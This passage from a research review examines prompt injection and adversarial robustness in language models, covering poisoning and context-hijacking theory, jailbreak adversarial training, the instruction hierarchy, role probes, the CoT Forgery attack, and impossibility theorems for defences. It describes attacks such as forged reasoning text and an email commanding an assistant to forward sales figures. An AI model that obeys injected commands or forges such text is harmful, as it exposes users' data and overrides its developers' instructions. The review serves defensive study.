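*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) reports a similar result for a transformer that learns from rewards. The transformer reads a record of its past actions and the rewards they earned, then chooses the next action. During training, a population of attackers learned to falsify some of the rewards while the transformer learned to choose well despite the false rewards. On bandit problems, which are repeated choices between options with unknown pay-offs, it did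 better than algorithms that experts had designed for corrupted rewards. The attackers could falsify only a share of the rewards and were penalized for large changes, so the result does not cover unlimited corruption.

### What the attacks reveal about gradient descent

If a transformer predicts by taking one gradient step, Anwar's formula should control its predictions. The formula did control single linear layers trained in the usual way. The same false examples made the predictions of GPT-2-style models worse but did not move them to the attacker's target, however many layers the models had. These models therefore do not predict by taking one gradient step, at least on inputs this unusual.

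The transformers might take many steps, which would fit Akyürek's finding that deep transformers match least squares on ordinary problems. Yet attacks transferred poorly between least squares and the transformers, and their answers diverged more as the target moved further from the truth. Two methods can agree on typical inputs and differ elsewhere, so a close match on honest prompts is weak evidence of how a model will respond to hostile ones.

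Attacks transferred well between small transformers, but poorly between large ones that differed only in their random starting weights. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the same training recipe can produce different learning algorithms. They acknowledge that the models may instead run one algorithm in different numerical forms, and that the attacks exploit those details. If so, the poor transfer of attacks from least squares is weak evidence about which algorithm the models use. The failure of the attack based on the one-step formula is better evidence, because that attack exploits the formula itself and would work on any exact version of it.

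### True examples that mislead

An attacker can sometimes change a model's answer without using false examples. GPT-2 correctly answers that Rafael Nadal's best sport is tennis, but it may answer "basketball" after repeated statements that Nadal is not good at basketball. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse this effect in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*.

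In their mathematical version, a linear transformer sorts points into two classes. It remembers a typical boundary between the classes from training and adjusts it with one gradient step per layer. The attacker takes a point very close to the query but just across the true boundary, and repeats it N times with its correct label, which is the opposite of the query's. Li and colleagues assume that training has found the best starting boundary and step size, and they derive an upper limit on the error:

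$$\text{error}\le c_1-c_2\left(1-\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)\right)^{L}$$

Here n is the number of examples per training prompt, d the number of dimensions, L the number of layers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The symbol Θ̃ means "of this order", ignoring constants and logarithms. If Nd/n is 0.5, and ignoring those factors, the bracketed term raised to the power L is 0.50 for one layer, 0.56 for two and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61. Deeper models are safer because they take smaller steps and each step responds only to the remaining error, but most of the benefit comes from the first few layers.

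In their experiments, deeper models and models trained on longer prompts withstood more misleading examples. With enough of these examples, though, accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Anwar and colleagues found no such benefit from depth, but their attackers could use arbitrary numbers, and their models had no memorised answer to rely on.

Checking facts would not stop this attack, because every example is true. Any learner that treats its examples as a fair sample will be misled if an attacker selects them. The learning rule is also partly at fault, because it counts every copy of the same point as new evidence. If it counted repeated points only once, the attacker would have to find more varied examples.

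### Safeguards that carry over to new tasks

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) examines whether a model can learn a new task from its prompt without losing the robustness it acquired in training. The attacker leaves the examples in the prompt unaltered and makes a small change to the query. This is closer to altering an image than to prompt injection.

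They assume that each input has a few strong features and many weak ones, and that a small change can reverse the weak ones. A single linear layer with ordinary training weights each feature in proportion to its strength. After adversarial training, the layer weights each feature in proportion to the square of its strength, so weak features matter much less. If strong features are 20 times as large as weak ones, the ordinary layer becomes vulnerable when weak features outnumber strong ones by about 20 to 1, and the adversarially trained layer becomes vulnerable at about 400 to 1.

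*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extended the theory to deeper linear transformers. With enough layers, training tasks and examples, adversarial training reduces the error under attack to the lowest any classifier could reach. Ordinary training does not reach this minimum even with unlimited data, except on the simplest tasks. The theory covers new tasks only if they have the same statistical structure as the training tasks, apart from a rotation.

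Both studies also tested image classification. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then on images altered by an attacker.

| Images | Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | One linear layer | 94% / 4% | 93% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | One linear layer | 91% / 20% | 89% / 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | One linear layer | 68% / 21% | 64% / 34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Six softmax layers | 77.4% / 27.6% | 67.0% / 52.8% |
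| Caltech-256 | Six softmax layers | 78.0% / 23.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 10 percentage points. Kumano proved that some loss can persist however much data the model has. The robust learner may also need many more examples in its prompt. Kumano and colleagues showed that if the attacks in training are too strong, the best weights for a single layer are all zero, so the model gives no useful answer.

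The models learned new tasks from their prompts and stayed robust, which matters for premise 4. In the retraining argument's terms, those prompts changed the models' effective weights, so such a change doesn't automatically erase a safeguard. Neither study included hostile examples.

### A theory of adversarial training for language models

Two further studies use linear regression to explain why adversarial training protects language models from jailbreaks. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that Anwar's attacker can use numbers of any size, whereas someone attacking a language model must choose from a finite vocabulary. They limit how far their attacker can move each of the last M examples. For a single linear layer, they derive an upper limit on the error that depends on √M_test/M_train, where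 M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the later attack. Doubling the length of the attacks in training should therefore maintain the same protection when later attacks become four times as long.

They tested this on five open language models, using attacks that append a string of tokens to a harmful request. When the attack was the same kind as in training, the correlation between its success rate and the predicted ratio was above 0.7 in every model. For other attacks the correlation was often weak, in some cases because training had already reduced their success rate to almost zero. The results support the general idea that success rises with the length of the attack and falls with the length used in training. They are weaker evidence for the square root, since many other formulas with the same pattern would also fit.

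In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) study a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. It alters the vectors representing the tokens instead of searching for hostile text. They again analyse one linear layer, and replace the true training objective with an upper bound that is easier to solve. Their bound on the error under attack falls as the alterations in training get larger.

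Part of that improvement may come from learning less. Take one-dimensional inputs with variance 1, leave the token vectors unscaled and supply many honest examples. Fu and Wang's solution then reduces to

$$\hat y=\frac{w\,x_q}{1+\epsilon^2}$$

where w is the true weight and ε is the size of the alterations. With w = 2, x_q = 3 and ε = 1, the layer predicts 3 instead of 6. As ε grows, the prediction approaches zero whatever the examples are. False examples can't mislead such a layer, but honest ones can't teach it anything either.

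The language models in their experiments also performed worse as they became harder to jailbreak. On Mistral 7B, the success rate of one standard jailbreak fell from 74.6 to 7.4 per cent, but the model's win rate against an older reference model fell from 91.0 to 15.8 per cent. On Llama 2, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 41.0 to 23.6 per cent and the win rate from 86.7 to 67.5 per cent.

Fu and Wang then added a penalty, suggested by their theory, that kept the token vectors from stretching too much in some directions and too little in others. Mistral's win rate rose to 29.1 per cent, with almost the same protection. However, they had also cut the weight on the safety part of the training from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the gain. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference, so the experiment only weakly supports the theory.

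### From regression to an email

Premise 4 is a claim about every trained safeguard, so a counterexample in small models is enough to refute it. Such a counterexample wouldn't show that anyone can make a language model safe. In regression, the attacker supplies false evidence about a hidden rule, and none of these theorems describes what determines whether a language model follows a command in an email.

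Robust statistics also protects a system only when most of its data comes from honest sources. It might help an assistant that compares twenty reviews of a product, one of them hostile. It doesn't help when a user asks for a summary of a single email from a stranger, because the stranger wrote all of the evidence.

The email assistant has an advantage over the regression learner, which must guess from the numbers alone which example is false. If the learner were told that the attacker supplied (2, −16), it could ignore that example and use (1, 2). The program that assembles the assistant's context can identify the text that came from the stranger, so if the model could keep track of the source, it would not have to detect the attack from the wording.

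## How models tell who is speaking

Programs usually use role tags to mark which text came from a third party. But the tags are part of the same text, so the model has to learn in training what they mean and how much weight to give them. If it learns this badly, it can mistake a third party's command for the user's.

### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

Early language models had no roles. A user who typed "What is 1+1?" might get "What is 2+2?" back, because the model just continued the text. Users therefore wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, which made an answer the likely continuation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces today's role tags to this trick. Software now inserts the tags, usually as reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, so an attacker can normally only imitate them. The usual roles are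 system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its final answer.

A tag identifies a source but doesn't determine how much authority that source has. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed an order in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions agreed. The team split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. In the second, a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the model learned to give the answer it would have given without the lower one. The team treated every instruction in a web page or tool output as one to ignore.

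The training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent for kinds of attack absent from the training data. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed.

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the resulting rule as

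$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\emptyset\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and C_i is the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting down from the top role. Each role's instructions narrow the set of remaining responses, unless they would leave none, in which case the model ignores them.

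Applied literally, this rule would not protect the email assistant. The customer's request allows any response that contains a summary, and the stranger's command allows any response that forwards the sales figures. One response can do both, so the two sets of allowed responses overlap, and the rule would let the assistant follow the command. The assistant also needs the principle from Wallace's training data that instructions in tool output carry no authority.

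Other successors change the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the user's request relates to the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a five-level hierarchy and penalises violations near the top of it more heavily. Ordinary training data also teach some of the hierarchy by accident. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models in recorded conversations nearly always follow the system prompt, so a model trained on those conversations learns to give privileged tags more weight.

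### A measure of instruction-data separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the first formal measure of how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. They treat a model g as a function of two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task s, some data d and an extra instruction x, which they call a probe. The separation score compares the model's outputs when the probe is in the data with its outputs when the probe is in the instructions:

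$$\text{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\;D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

D measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ. A model that only joined its two inputs together would behave the same way in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the set of possible outputs is too large. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe is the question "What is a group of crows called?" If the probe is in the data and "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of analysing it. The empirical separation score is based only on the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model does not answer when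 they are in the data. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions. If a model answers 80 of 100 probes in the instructions, and answers 20 of those 80 again when they are in the data, its utility is 80 per cent and its separation is 75 per cent.

The test set has 9,160 such cases. The table gives results for some of the nine models with no defence, with the best of several prompts telling the model which part to obey, and after fine-tuning.

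| Model | Separation, no defence | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, no defence | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | Not tested | 83.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | Not tested | 79.2% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 13.3% | 30.8% | 97.0% | 84.8% | 69.2% |
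| Average of seven open models | 37.5% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 67.8% | 50.0% |

Within a family, the larger or newer model was often worse at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models score well because they can't do two tasks at once. They doubt that scale alone will solve the problem and think it may require a change of architecture, a view supported by the loss of utility after fine-tuning. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test without defences was harsh because the researchers put the data in the user's message, where models learn to expect requests. GPT-4's rise from 20.8 to 95.3 per cent shows how much the scores depended on that arrangement, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test set. Even at 95.3 per cent, it carried out hundreds of probes that it should only have processed as data.

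The probes are harmless, so the score measures ordinary confusion, not resistance to an attacker. A high score also does not show why a model separates instructions from data, since a model that treated whatever came late in its context as data would score well without using the tags. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a design that marks the source of text inside the network, uses the same test set.

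### Knowing the role or knowing the attack

If a model reads the stranger's email and doesn't forward the sales figures, it may have identified the command as coming from an email and therefore carrying no authority, an ability called role perception. Or it may have learned from training that requests to send confidential files to outside addresses are usually attacks. Role perception should also work against commands in unfamiliar wording, whereas memorised patterns may fail.

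Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that standard tests can't separate these explanations, because the attack always sits in the untrusted part. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace's and gave it system prompts that told it to refuse certain requests. They then added a sentence cancelling those restrictions, either in the user's message, where the model should ignore it, or in the system prompt, where it comes from the developer. Training against attacks had made the model less responsive to who was speaking. The original model refused 100 per cent of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74 per cent when it was in the system prompt, while the fine-tuned model refused 99.8 and 99.2 per cent of the time.

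Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to see what a model learns when it has no attacks to memorise. In each example, the user's text could be read as data or as a request. The model resisted 90 per cent of one set of attacks but only 33 per cent of each of two others. It had partly learned to recognise roles by the type of task. Its outputs hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to the latter two sets of attacks from 33 per cent to 96 and 72 per cent.

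The model's other shortcut was to treat text near the beginning as privileged, whatever its tag. Putting a few bland sentences before the developer's main instruction cut the success rate on one test from 100 per cent to below 50, and blank tokens had a similar effect. More varied training data reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to appear as developers remove old ones. They prefer to strengthen the signal that separates system text from user text by leaving a gap between the two in the position numbers.

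The swapping test suggests a way to check a model that resists an attack. If the customer asks the assistant to forward the same file to the same address, a model with role perception should do it or at least ask for confirmation, while a model that only recognises the pattern should still refuse. Behaviour can't settle every case, because a model might represent the source correctly and still give it too little weight. Those cases require examining the model's internals.

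### Probes that can learn only the tag

Ye and colleagues built role probes, which estimate a token's role from the model's internal vector at that token. They trained the probes on passages of web text, wrapping each passage in the tags of every role in turn. Because the words stayed the same, the probes could tell the roles apart only by the effect of the tags. Real conversations would not have worked as training data, because users' messages differ from a model's reasoning in style as well as in their tags, and the probes could have learned either. The researchers trained one probe at each layer on about 1,250 tagged sequences, and took care that the probes could not infer the role from a token's position.

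A probe takes a token's internal vector and gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probability of the user role "Userness". They first applied the probes to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, about growing tomatoes. With correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent CoTness, and the rest of the conversation 5 per cent or less. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85 per cent CoTness and 2 per cent Userness.

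They then tested four open models on 200 conversations and put users' messages inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command that reads like a user's. If tags determined how the models internally represented the messages, Userness should have fallen to about zero.

| Model | Userness with user tags | Userness with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
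| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The system role depended on position instead, as Wang and colleagues' results would suggest. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100 per cent as system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt starting at the hundredth token scored about 5 per cent.

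These results show that style and tags shift the internal vectors in overlapping directions, and that style shifts them more. The probes can't establish Ye and colleagues' further conclusion that the boundary does not exist inside the model. The probes were trained to separate tags on text whose style never varied with the tag, so nothing in their training made them ignore style. Another direction in the same vectors might record the tag independently of style, and the tag remains in the context, where later tokens can attend to it. Training probes on text whose style and tag disagree would show whether the tag information survives.

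### From confusion to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues tested whether such confusion matters with an attack called CoT Forgery, which places text resembling the model's own reasoning in a user's message or a web page. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests without the attack, and with about 60 per cent on average with it. The GPT-5 models were more resistant, complying with 17 to 52 per cent of the requests under attack. In a test where an agent read a web page, ordinary injections succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on all but one model, and forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 per cent.

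Absurd justifications in the forged text worked about as well as plausible ones (60 against 63 per cent), but style made a large difference. When another model reworded the text in plainer language and kept the argument, success on gpt-oss-20b fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Average CoTness fell from 79 to 29 per cent. The original forged text had scored higher on this measure than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that style affects success, but weaker evidence about how it does so, because rewording changes many things at once.

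To test ordinary injections more cleanly, the researchers kept one command fixed, put it inside 212 frames that suggested different sources, and hid the result in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 per cent in the group with the highest. They measured Userness only on the words of the command, before the model generated anything. The relation held after they controlled for the role that each frame declared. In their regression, ten extra percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. But all the attempts used a single model, gpt-oss-20b, and only ten web pages.

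### Whether role confusion is the cause

After repeating the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful requests, Mogford, a professional red-teamer, objected that a measurement can predict an outcome without helping to cause it, as a thermometer reading predicts illness. The results were in the same direction as the original ones, but CoTness no longer predicted success among texts of the same style, and about 95 per cent of the internal difference between styled and reworded text lay outside the directions that the probes use.

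Mogford then tried to change the model's internal vectors directly. Pushing them along the probe's reasoning direction had little effect on the attack. Pushing them in a direction chosen specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the method was too weak to settle anything. Replacing the vectors of the styled text with those of the reworded text cut the attack's success rate from 75 to 25 per cent, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford withdrew an initial conclusion that role confusion played no causal role in the attack and left the question open.

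One of the paper's three researchers replied that its causal claim never depended on the model using the probe's direction. The researcher argued that the frames work like a randomised experiment because they change the command's apparent source but not the command itself, so anything else that could explain the rise in both Userness and success would have to be role identity or a component of it. This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that a frame affects success only by changing the apparent role, and a frame might also make the command more conspicuous. The paper's regression gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because frames that declared a user succeeded more often than their Userness alone would predict. Errors in measuring Userness could also produce that result.

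*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) is an independent test on two newer models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. It compares 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless prompts and separates the injections that succeeded from those that failed. Each score below is the chance that a random injection ranks above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The role measure is how much the text resembles system text. Attention Tracker measures how far attention moves away from the trusted instruction, and PIShield is a probe trained to detect injections.

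| Measure | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role probe detected successful injections better than failed ones on both models, as the role-confusion account predicts, but the gap was small on Gemma. Attention was a better predictor of success, though it may partly reflect the hijacking itself, since a model has to attend to a command to carry it out.

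PIShield's results show that detecting an injection differs from resisting it. Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. In 47 per cent of 634 turns where a probe had flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. Misperceived roles can't fully explain such cases. The evidence suggests that failures of both perception and obedience occur, although Ye and colleagues present prompt injection as a failure of perception rather than of obedience.

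### Whether the failure is structural

Ye and colleagues call the cause "structural" and expect developers to keep patching attacks one by one until models achieve real role perception. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted that forecast at length in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (June 2026). Willison (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a post named after the paper, read the paper as confirming that models cannot tell roles apart.

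The experiments show only how four open models, of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, represent roles after current training. They don't test whether different training would change the result. Style and tags almost always agree in the training data, which is why the researchers could not train their probes on conversations. A model trained on such data loses almost nothing by relying on style, which plausibly explains the result. "Structural" is accurate if it means that the weakness lies in the model's internal representations and not in a list of attacks it has yet to learn. But the experiments don't show that the weakness is inherent to the transformer architecture, and the paper leaves open how design and training could separate roles cleanly. Some theorists offer proofs that a model cannot recover the source of text, but those arguments are separate from these experiments.

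Wang and colleagues' swapped examples are a small test of the alternative, since they break the link between a role and its usual content. On a larger scale, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, on simple tasks such as never revealing a number given in the system prompt. An attacking model without safety training wrote lower-level messages to make GPT-5-Mini fail, tried them on its current version and revised them. Robustness rose from an average of 84.1 to 94.1 per cent over 16 tests, and from 44 to 100 per cent on an internal set of prompt injections against agents. The training slightly reduced quality in ordinary chat.

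Those injections were fixed in advance, so Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models. The attackers could adjust each attempt and earned bounties for success. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one, though they made more attempts per task against the trained one. When a second copy of the model checked its answers, the figure was 7.1 per cent.

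The trained model seems to have learned more than to refuse anything suspicious. On harmless requests that resemble attacks, drawn from outside its training tasks, it scored 90 per cent, against 91 before training. That fits role perception better than it fits a list of forbidden patterns, but the gains could still come from recognising a wider range of attacks. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training. They did not examine the defending model's internal vectors. Role probes applied before and after its training would show whether the tags had gained influence relative to style.

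## What the impossibility theorems prove

Guo and colleagues' training made GPT-5-Mini harder to hijack but not immune. Although more training might lower the attacks' success rate further, several theorists have offered proofs that a particular kind of defence (training, filtering or written rules) can never bring it to zero. Most of the mathematics is correct, but the assumptions are often narrower than the papers' titles suggest, and some of the proofs are about something other than prompt injection.

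### Whether a transformer erases the source of text

The proof most directly about transformers is *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, by Pant, Lohani and Kumar, who compare prompt injection to the buffer overflows of older software. It covers decisions that carry authority, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory. These decisions may depend on what an untrusted text means, but not on how its author encoded it. For trusted instructions s and untrusted texts u and u′, the requirement is

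$$u\equiv u'\ \Rightarrow\ \Pi\,Y(s,u)=\Pi\,Y(s,u')$$

Here ≡ means "has the same meaning for the task", Y is the model's probability distribution over possible actions, and Π keeps only the part of Y that concerns decisions with authority. Pant and colleagues call this property Semantic-Faithful Control.

A model can satisfy the equation and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, an email assistant would satisfy it by forwarding the sales figures whenever an email contained a request for them, in plain words or in any encoding. An assistant that summarised plain emails but refused encoded ones would violate the equation, although attackers would gain nothing. The equation also requires exactly equal probabilities, so a change from one in a million to two in a million counts as a violation.

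The first step of the proof imagines a classifier that sees one internal vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions of vectors. Suppose a feature appears in 95 per cent of the vectors from trusted text and 5 per cent of those from untrusted text, and no test separates them better. Then TV is 0.9, and even the best classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The error is zero only if TV is 1, meaning the two distributions do not overlap.

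The distributions of the vectors that first enter the model certainly overlap, because a word such as "forward" has the same vector whoever wrote it. But later layers add information about the surrounding text, including the role tags. Pant and colleagues list overlap in those layers as an assumption and do not prove it.

Another theorem gives a reason to doubt that assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proves that two different prompts almost never leave a transformer with the same vector at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the final vectors is a very smooth function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first possibility by describing weights that give the two prompts different vectors.

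In a toy model that turns a prompt of two numbers (a, b) into a + θb, the prompts (1, 2) and (3, 1) give the same output only if the weight θ is exactly 2. A weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 2. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a finite number of gradient descent steps cannot move randomly chosen weights to values where two prompts give the same output. Since only finitely many prompts fit in a context of fixed length, the result holds for all of them at once.

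They then compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six language models and found no collisions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest prompts were 0.62 apart at the last layer, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text of a prompt from the internal vectors by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. The theorem has exceptions, such as models that give two tokens identical vectors and models whose developers have rounded the numbers to save memory.

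Two contexts can contain the same words, with the stranger's email inside tool tags in one and inside user tags in the other. By this theorem, the different tags produce different internal vectors. If an attacker cannot produce real tags, no sequence of tokens can be both trusted and untrusted, so TV is 1 in the later layers and the lowest possible error is zero.

This makes the information about a text's source available in principle, but a model won't necessarily use it. The trace may be too faint for later layers to detect, and Ye and colleagues' role probes suggest that current models rely more on the text's style than on its source. Better training might correct that, but it couldn't if the transformer erased the information.

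### Whether attackers can forge the tags

Pant and colleagues reply that an attacker can forge the tags, since they belong to the same vocabulary as everything else. This is true of markers written in ordinary characters, such as XML tags, which anyone can type. Whether an attacker can forge the reserved tokens that most chat models use depends on the program that assembles the context.

If the program disables reserved tokens when it tokenizes the email, a typed copy of a tag becomes a string of ordinary tokens, so the model receives a different sequence from the real tag. If the program mistakenly leaves them enabled, the tokenizer turns the typed copy into the real token, and no model of any design could tell the two apart. That mistake can be fixed in the program without changing the model.

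Pant and colleagues support their argument by counting shared vocabulary. Across three tokenizers, 61.5 to 82.3 per cent of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. However, the count left out special tokens, the ones in dispute. Unforgeable tags remove the proof's obstacle but don't make the model safe, because it may still treat an imitation as genuine even if it could in principle tell the two apart.

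### From untested inputs to certain failure

Nobody would dispute the second step of the proof, that untrusted text reaches the model's decisions through attention.

The third step is about training. An attacker can express one meaning in an unlimited number of ways, and training covers only some of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. This reasoning is right, but the step's conclusion, that the required equation "fails" for an encoding that training did not cover, does not follow from it. The missing guarantee means only that nobody can be sure in advance whether the equation holds. Someone who has practised a few hundred additions has probably never added 48,613 and 7,904, but will very likely get it right anyway.

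Qiu and colleagues' hand-built transformer shows that the architecture does not force a failure either. The theorem does not settle whether training on ordinary text could produce weights that stop emails from acting as commands, and that question remains open.

The strict form of the property probably fails in almost every transformer. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two encodings of the same message produce different internal vectors, so they will generally give slightly different probabilities too. Differences this small need not change what the assistant does.

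The theorem shows only that testing alone cannot certify a trained model as perfectly safe, which is true of any software too complex to test on every input. Pant and colleagues say much the same in their discussion, where they write that the result rules out guarantees but not useful defences. They also exclude from its scope models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose attention blocks untrusted text from certain decisions, and systems in which an outside program authorises tool use.

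Pant and colleagues' measurements add little support. They ran 300 leaked system prompts and 300 user messages from a public chat collection through Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at the first layer measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They infer that the model begins to separate instructions from user text but cannot keep them apart.

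The figures cannot go into the error formula because this measure is not the total variation distance. The measure can also be small when two groups do not overlap. If every vector in one group were 1.00 and every vector in the other 1.01, the discrepancy would be close to zero on a typical scale, even though the groups would be easy to tell apart. The texts differed in topic and style as well as source, so the model may have separated a company's chatbot rules from a user's question because they read differently. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same text inside different tags.

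Pant and colleagues also attacked Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with five well-known kinds of injection, under a system prompt for a financial service. Both models refused all five. The attacks changed the length and wording of some answers, which shows that hostile text affects the output. But Pant and colleagues concede that the decision to refuse did not change, so these cases do not strictly violate the property. They attribute the refusals to training laid over an internal geometry that is identical in both models, but they report internal vectors only for Llama.

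### A filter that rewrites prompts

Other theorems concern the defences around a model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a filter D that receives each prompt and passes a prompt, possibly a different one, to the model. A function f scores how badly the model behaves on a prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. A designer might want three things from the filter:

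- Similar prompts should get similar rewrites (continuity).
- Safe prompts should pass through unchanged (utility preservation).
- Every prompt should be safe after filtering (completeness).

According to the theorem, no filter has all three properties if some prompts are safe, some are unsafe, and the space of prompts has no gaps. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so the theorem itself is not in doubt.

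A simple example uses prompts on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and a threshold of 0.5. The filter leaves safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Safe prompts can be arbitrarily close to 0.5, so a continuous filter must leave 0.5 unchanged too. That prompt still scores 0.5, which is not below the threshold, so the filter is incomplete.

A continuous filter can still work on every prompt but one. Suppose it replaces every x above 0.5 with 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. It then fails only at 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold a little below the point where real harm begins, so that this failure causes no harm.

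A discontinuous filter avoids even this failure. The example in the paper leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replaces all the others with 0:

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } x<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if } x\ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

Replacing each unsafe prompt with a harmless one makes every prompt safe and leaves the safe prompts unchanged. Ordinary filters work this way, but imperfectly, because they misjudge which prompts are unsafe. The theorem has no bearing on that problem, since it holds even when the designer knows f exactly and can therefore tell which prompts are unsafe.

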